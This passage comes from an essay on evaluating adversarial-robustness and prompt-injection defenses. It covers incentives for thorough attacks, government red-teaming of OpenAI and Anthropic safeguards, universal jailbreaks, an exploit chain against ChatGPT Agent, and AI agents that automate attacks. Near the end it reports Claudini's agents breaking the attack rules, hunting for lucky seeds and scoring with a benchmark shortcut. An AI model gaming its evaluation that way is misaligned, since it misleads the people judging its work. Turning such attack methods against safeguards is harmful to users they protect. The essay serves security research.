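With 1,000 images, the uncertainty from sampling is only about three percentage points either way, so neither side could blame the choice of images for missing its prediction by a wide margin. The dispute might then have gone like this:

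| What happened | What would happen under the protocol |
|---|---|
| The authors released incomplete code | They have to declare the code complete, and may notice that the rounding is missing |
| Carlini broke the first version | He breaks it in the same way, and the arbiter records a figure far below 40% |
| The authors added a component that the paper did not describe | They submit it as their one amendment and describe it |
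| Carlini broke the second version | He breaks it in the same way, and the test is over |
| He sent six emails and appealed to the program chairs | The defenders have missed their deadline, and the second result stands |
| The authors released two more versions | They can propose them as a new defense, with a new claim |

The protocol would have prevented the third and fourth rounds, and the first as well if the authors had noticed the missing component while preparing the frozen code. Carlini would not have had to ask the program chairs for help. The chairs apparently had no way to make the authors produce the code, but an arbiter could enforce a deadline that both sides had already accepted.

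But the protocol would not have found the bug in the original evaluation, because freezing a program leaves its bugs in place. The authors would have run their faulty attack, believed the result, and predicted a high score. The arbiter would have recorded that prediction with no reason to doubt it. Someone still had to read the code and try a different attack, as Carlini did without any agreement.

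A test restricted to CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would also have left out the paper's strangest figures, which were for handwritten digits and which Carlini could see were impossible before he ran anything. Rivals negotiating a fair test might well drop an odd result on another dataset to keep the test simple, and then nobody would have to explain it.

The protocol might not have been quicker, either. Its three periods add up to 90 days, and the actual dispute took a little over three months from the second attack to the last revision of Carlini's paper. The two sides would also have needed time to agree on terms, which psychologists found to be the slow part. It would be odd to spend weeks negotiating over an attack that takes one line of code. A conference could avoid most of the negotiation by adopting standard terms for every defense it accepts, though this would be closer to a shared rule than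 to a collaboration.

The benefit would have been a clear result. Sabre's authors could still have explained away the second failure, as Kahneman would have expected, but readers could have compared that explanation with the authors' prediction of 80%. Readers would also have known exactly which two versions had failed.

Different parts of the protocol would have helped in other disputes. In Fort's case, the arbiter's separate measurement would have exposed the attackers' bug before publication, and both sides would have had to agree on one model. In the honeypot dispute, a frozen copy of the amended defense would have removed the remaining doubt about what the 2021 attack broke.

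The limit of one amendment is the most debatable term, because a sound idea may need several repairs. The teams in NIST's cryptography competition could amend their designs after every round, but they had years, and many people were attacking the same schemes. When one person does all the attacking, unlimited amendments let the defenders decide how much unpaid work that person has to do.

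## Would a partner attack as hard as a rival?

The protocol imagined for Sabre assumes that Carlini would attack as hard under an agreement as he did alone. That is easy to believe of Carlini, who had no stake in Sabre's success, but less so of a partner who joins the defenders before publication and expects to be a coauthor of their paper.

Defenders can give a partner working code and the correct settings. The partner may find a flaw before anyone relies on the defense, and the two sides can write a single account of what failed and why. But the partner may work more slowly and less independently, and may lose control over what gets published and the freedom to attack in ways the defenders did not foresee.

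### Why authors rarely break their own defenses

Researchers know their own defense better than anyone else does, and Nasr and colleagues advise them to spend some time attacking it by hand because they are often best placed to find its weaknesses. Yet when Tramèr's team broke thirteen defenses in 2020, the defenders had in every case missed the attack that worked. *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) reports that ten of the thirteen papers did include a real attempt at an adaptive attack. Some defenders argued at length that their defense did more than make gradients hard to follow, when that was all it did.

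Carlini offers three explanations. First, attacking a defense properly is difficult, especially for people trained in machine learning rather than security. Second, expert reviewers are scarce, and each of the three leading machine-learning conferences was receiving 50 to 100 defense papers, so a few bad ones get through by luck. Third, someone who has spent six months building a defense "has no reason to seriously try and break" it, because success would leave them with a negative result that nobody will publish.

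He doesn't accuse anyone of planning a weak evaluation. Strong attacks take time, and authors who are short of time tend to spend it on required work.

A small model shows when self-interest would favour looking harder. Take a defense with a flaw that its authors would find if they searched for it. Publishing the defense is worth $V$ to them, and publishing the finding that it fails is worth $N$. If they publish without searching, someone else exposes the flaw with probability $r$, which costs them $L$. Leaving aside the time the search takes, they do better by searching only if

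$$N>V-rL .$$

Suppose $V$ and $L$ are both 10 and $N$ is 2. If there is a 10% chance that someone else will expose the flaw, publishing without searching is worth 9, much more than $N$. If the chance is 90%, it is worth only 1, less than $N$, so the authors should search. The numbers are invented, but they show that conferences can give authors more reason to search by making negative results worth more, and outsiders can do so by making later exposure more likely.

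### What a partner would lose by succeeding

A partner who will coauthor the defense paper has nearly the same motives as the other authors, because a successful attack would leave them all without a paper to publish. The partner would also struggle to publish the attack separately. *AutoAdvExBench* notes that academics don't usually consider breaking one defense a research contribution, which is why attack papers tend to cover eight, nine, ten or thirteen at once. Even fewer people would be interested in an attack on a defense that was never published. A rival who waits until a conference has accepted the defense can attack something more people care about.

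On incentives alone, then, an unpaid partner has less reason to attack hard than a rival does. The partner is probably still a better critic than the defenders, who have spent months on the idea.

The two sides might save the paper by narrowing its claim so that the successful attack falls outside the threat model. This is legitimate if they disclose it plainly. But Carlini thinks reviewers reject even good papers with restricted threat models because they expect impressive results against every kind of attacker. He would like conferences to accept more modest claims. That would raise $N$, and a partner could then break part of a defense without making the paper unpublishable.

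Participants in an adversarial collaboration promise each other to publish whatever they find, but that promise means little if no editor will accept the paper. Some psychology journals have addressed this problem with registered reports, where they review the question and method and commit to publishing before anyone knows the results. A machine-learning conference could make a similar commitment for a few promising defenses.

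It can also help to test a defense after a conference has accepted the paper. Carlini did this with the honeypots defense, so the defenders could no longer lose their publication and he could write up his attack separately.

### How much access helps

*AutoAdvExBench* also provides some evidence on how much an attacker gains from the defenders' help. Carlini, Rando and colleagues looked for image defenses on which to test AI attackers and found 211 suitable papers with public code. They could get the code for only 46 to run, usually after a few hours of trying. They blame most of the failures on outdated software and missing instructions, not errors in the research. Several defenders helped them, and they thank three by name. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), which re-examined nine defenses, Francesco Croce and colleagues likewise thank the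 defenders who answered their questions.

The AI attackers had the same trouble. The 46 papers yielded 51 versions of the code. The best single model in the first round of tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of them into a form it could attack, obtained a gradient from 22, and broke 11. Half of its 40 failures came before it began to attack.

The benchmark also includes 24 defenses that Carlini and a colleague had rewritten as simple, readable exercises for students. In the published version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the strongest combination of AI agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the original programs. The exercises may be easier for other reasons, but messy code seems to be the only thing protecting many defenses.

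Defenders can remove that obstacle on their own by releasing working code and a trained model. Partnership is more valuable when the defense is secret, as it usually is at companies that sell access to language models.

### Testers whom companies invite

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a US government institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release, as NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Both companies also work voluntarily with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Government testers are salaried and their publications don't depend on a defense surviving, so they avoid the academic partner's main conflict of interest.

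They also get far more access than an outsider. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the British testers working on safeguards against biological misuse could use unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI turned off individual safeguards so the testers could test the others separately, and made sure its system for banning suspicious accounts didn't interfere. From May 2025 the two teams met about once a week. The testers attacked, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers tried again. The testers produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

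Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar terms. Testers saw early versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, its records of known weaknesses, and the scores the classifiers gave during testing. One of the universal jailbreaks they found led Anthropic to redesign the safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

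These partners seem to have attacked hard. CAISI's team found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and at first thought neither was exploitable. They kept working and found a way to combine the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself. The combination succeeded about half the time and could have given an attacker control of the systems the agent was using. A test limited to jailbreaks would have missed it. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, whereas Carlini waited about two months for the Sabre code he had asked for.

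The extra access makes the findings harder to interpret. OpenAI points out that real attackers have none of these advantages and would have found some of the failures much harder to discover. It also says AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, developing a universal attack set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was finished.

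Readers have to take most of this on trust. The two companies published their accounts on the same day in September 2025, and the AI Security Institute referred readers to them in its own post. Neither company said who decides what the testers may publish, or gave enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. There are good reasons not to publish instructions for getting past a safeguard against biological weapons, but a company that writes the public account can also choose which failures to mention. OpenAI's policies also defined the misuse that the British team was testing for.

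Working with companies evidently leaves the AI Security Institute (AISI) free to announce that a safeguard has failed, though not always to say whose it was. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That May, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), a New York Times story, reported that AISI's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot despite its safeguards. The newspaper agreed not to name another system that the team had broken.

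### Attackers who also build defenses

Some researchers both build defenses and attack them. Aleksander Mądry, who helped develop adversarial training, co-wrote the 2020 paper that broke thirteen defenses. In the 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, some of the researchers even attacked work they had been involved in.

One of the main contributors, Chawin Sitawarin, had helped create StruQ, which trains a language model to keep its instructions separate from the data it reads. The team's attack on StruQ worked in every case they tried. They concluded that StruQ and similar defenses "offer no meaningful security against adaptive attacks". They also broke a defense they credit to Sander Schulhoff, another main contributor, and a commercial detector from Google, where several of them worked.

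Sitawarin co-authored that verdict, which shows that a defender can help publish a harsh result about his own work. It is weaker evidence that he would have found the result alone, because he ran a different set of attacks and Milad Nasr ran the one that defeated StruQ. StruQ's paper had also been public since the previous year, so the result could not have prevented its release.

StruQ's history also suggests that adding an experienced attacker to a defense team isn't enough to prevent an overly optimistic evaluation. David Wagner, who co-wrote the 2018 study that defeated most of the defenses it examined, also co-wrote StruQ and MetaSecAlign, a later defense against prompt injection. Nasr's team broke both, which showed that their published evaluations had been too optimistic. Wagner may well have improved the designs, and nobody outside the teams knows how much time he spent attacking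 them.

Known attackers also designed *Defeating prompt injections by design* (2025), whose ten authors include Carlini and Tramèr. Their defense limits what an injected instruction can make the surrounding system do, so security depends less on the model recognizing the instruction. Five of the ten also worked on the paper with Nasr, which attacks twelve defenses but not this one. The omission may be innocent, since the twelve represent four common techniques and this defense uses a different approach. Still, if the best attackers start building defenses, other people will have to attack those defenses.

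Rival companies have also tested each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran in-house safety tests on the other's released models and published the findings. Each gave the other useful access, with some external safeguards relaxed. But each company chose its own tests, and the tests were more about how models behave than whether a particular defense works.

None of these projects meets the three requirements of the Pennsylvania project. Nasr's co-authors agreed with each other about the defenses they attacked. The government testers and the companies were trying to fix safeguards, and they did not announce beforehand what result would count as a refutation. OpenAI and Anthropic did not design a joint test. Nobody seems to have published a robustness study labeled as an adversarial collaboration, or a count of joint projects between attackers and defenders, so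 the claim that the two sides rarely collaborate rests on the absence of known examples.

### How far AI can attack defenses unaided

Partners are scarce partly because few people attack defenses. Carlini told The Cognitive Revolution that the papers he has co-written had probably broken more image defenses than all other papers combined. If the three leading conferences each received 50 to 100 defenses a year, a single attacker who spent a week on each defense would need three to six years to get through one year's 150 to 300 submissions.

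In 2020 the "key message" from Tramèr and colleagues was that adaptive attacks "*cannot* be automated" and always need careful tuning to the defense, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defenses. AutoAttack's failures show that they were right about fixed strategies. But an AI agent can read a defense's code and write a new attack for it, so tailoring an attack no longer necessarily requires a person.

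AI agents broke 37% of the real defense programs in *AutoAdvExBench*, which already contradicts a literal reading of the 2020 claim. A defense counts as broken if an attack cuts its accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unaltered images. The models might have seen published breaks of some defenses in training, but giving a model the relevant attack paper did not help it much. These results are from 2025, and AI models have become much better at programming since, so they could probably break a larger share today.

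In 2026, *Claudini* gave agents the harder job of inventing attack algorithms that would work on models they had not practised on. The agents started with 33 existing algorithms and repeatedly wrote, tested and revised new ones. Against an OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content, their best algorithm succeeded on 80% of test requests, compared with 48% for the best existing one.

The automated attackers needed human work to build on. Claude Opus 4.6 did far worse when it started with only one earlier attack, even though it could search the internet. Most improvements came from combining and tuning published methods, and fundamentally new ideas were rare. Attackers who publish their code therefore also supply material for automated attackers.

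Results for MetaSecAlign show how much a defense's score depends on which automated attacker tests it. *AutoDojo* (2026) introduced an attacker that rewrites prompt injections based on a defended agent's responses. *CoDeL* (2026), which proposes a competing defense, used that attacker to test MetaSecAlign.

| Test of MetaSecAlign | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, reported by its designers | 2% |
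| AutoDojo's attacker, in the *CoDeL* paper | 18.9% |
| Automated search by Nasr and colleagues | 96% |
| Algorithm written by AI agents in *Claudini* | 100% |

The tests differ in important ways. *Claudini*'s attackers had the model's weights and needed it to print just one word, while AutoDojo's attacker saw only the agent's responses. But a reader who knew only the second figure might think the defense was fairly strong.

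With equal budgets, AutoDojo's attacker succeeded 33.4% of the time against a defense called DataFilter, compared with 5.7% for the best earlier attack. Against another defense, Progent, it succeeded only 7.7% of the time. Progent may be more secure, or breaking it may require a different attacker.

*AgentDyn* (2026) interprets such low figures more optimistically, concluding that attacks now lag behind defenses in this area. None of the attacks its researchers wrote by hand for three recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic succeeded more than 5.6% of the time. The newest models do seem to resist simple injections well, but a different attack might do much better, as happened with MetaSecAlign.

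### Whether a cheap critic can replace a partner

Carlini's objection about motives still applies when the attacker is automated, because the authors who choose it, set its budget and report its results care whether the paper gets published.

Self-tests from 2026 vary widely in how many tries the attacker gets. *CAITLYN* (2026) allowed five attempts per input, and 38 of 113 previously blocked attacks got through. *RATION* (2026) gave its attackers a description of the defense and up to 200 runs per task. Earlier in the year, other researchers had found that some prompt-injection defenses held for about 250 rounds before collapsing. The studies may not count rounds the same way, but a test with only five attempts shows little about a persistent attacker. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gave its own attackers ten rounds and found that earlier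 tests of defenses for web-browsing agents covered only a limited range of adaptive attacks.

Authors also decide which attackers to report. *APEX* (2026) tried AutoDojo's attacker in one setting but left that setting out of its stress tests because the attacker did little better there than the original attacks. This was reasonable, and the paper disclosed it, but another team could use the same freedom to leave out an attack that worked.

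A conference could avoid the problem by running the attacker itself. In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, model fees were $0.51 to $3.74 per defense. At the higher price, testing 300 submissions would cost about $1,100 in fees. The conference would also need computing time and would have to get the code to run. Authors would have a good reason to supply working code if the conference rejected papers without it. *Claudini* proposes a similar minimum standard, arguing that a robustness claim isn't credible if the defense can't survive attacks developed by AI agents.

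If anyone could test a published defense for a few dollars, $r$ would approach 1, and authors would also have a selfish reason to find the flaw first. They would no longer need a partner to catch routine mistakes like the one Carlini found in Sabre.

Human attackers are still useful on harder problems. In Nasr's study, the human competitors together broke scenarios that the automated search could not, although there were hundreds of competitors. CAISI's team found its attack on ChatGPT Agent by combining expertise from two fields, and used ChatGPT Agent itself to help.

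People also have to check that an automated attack followed the rules. One of *Claudini*'s agents ran out of real improvements and began to exceed the permitted attack length and search for lucky random seeds. These tricks failed on test cases it had not seen. Another agent found a shortcut that scored well on the benchmark, even on unseen cases, without producing a better attack, so the researchers had to rule it out themselves. They could do so because they had already decided what would count as a real success. The attackers and defenders of a tool such as Glaze disagreed about that, so a faster attacker would mostly have produced more images for them to dispute.
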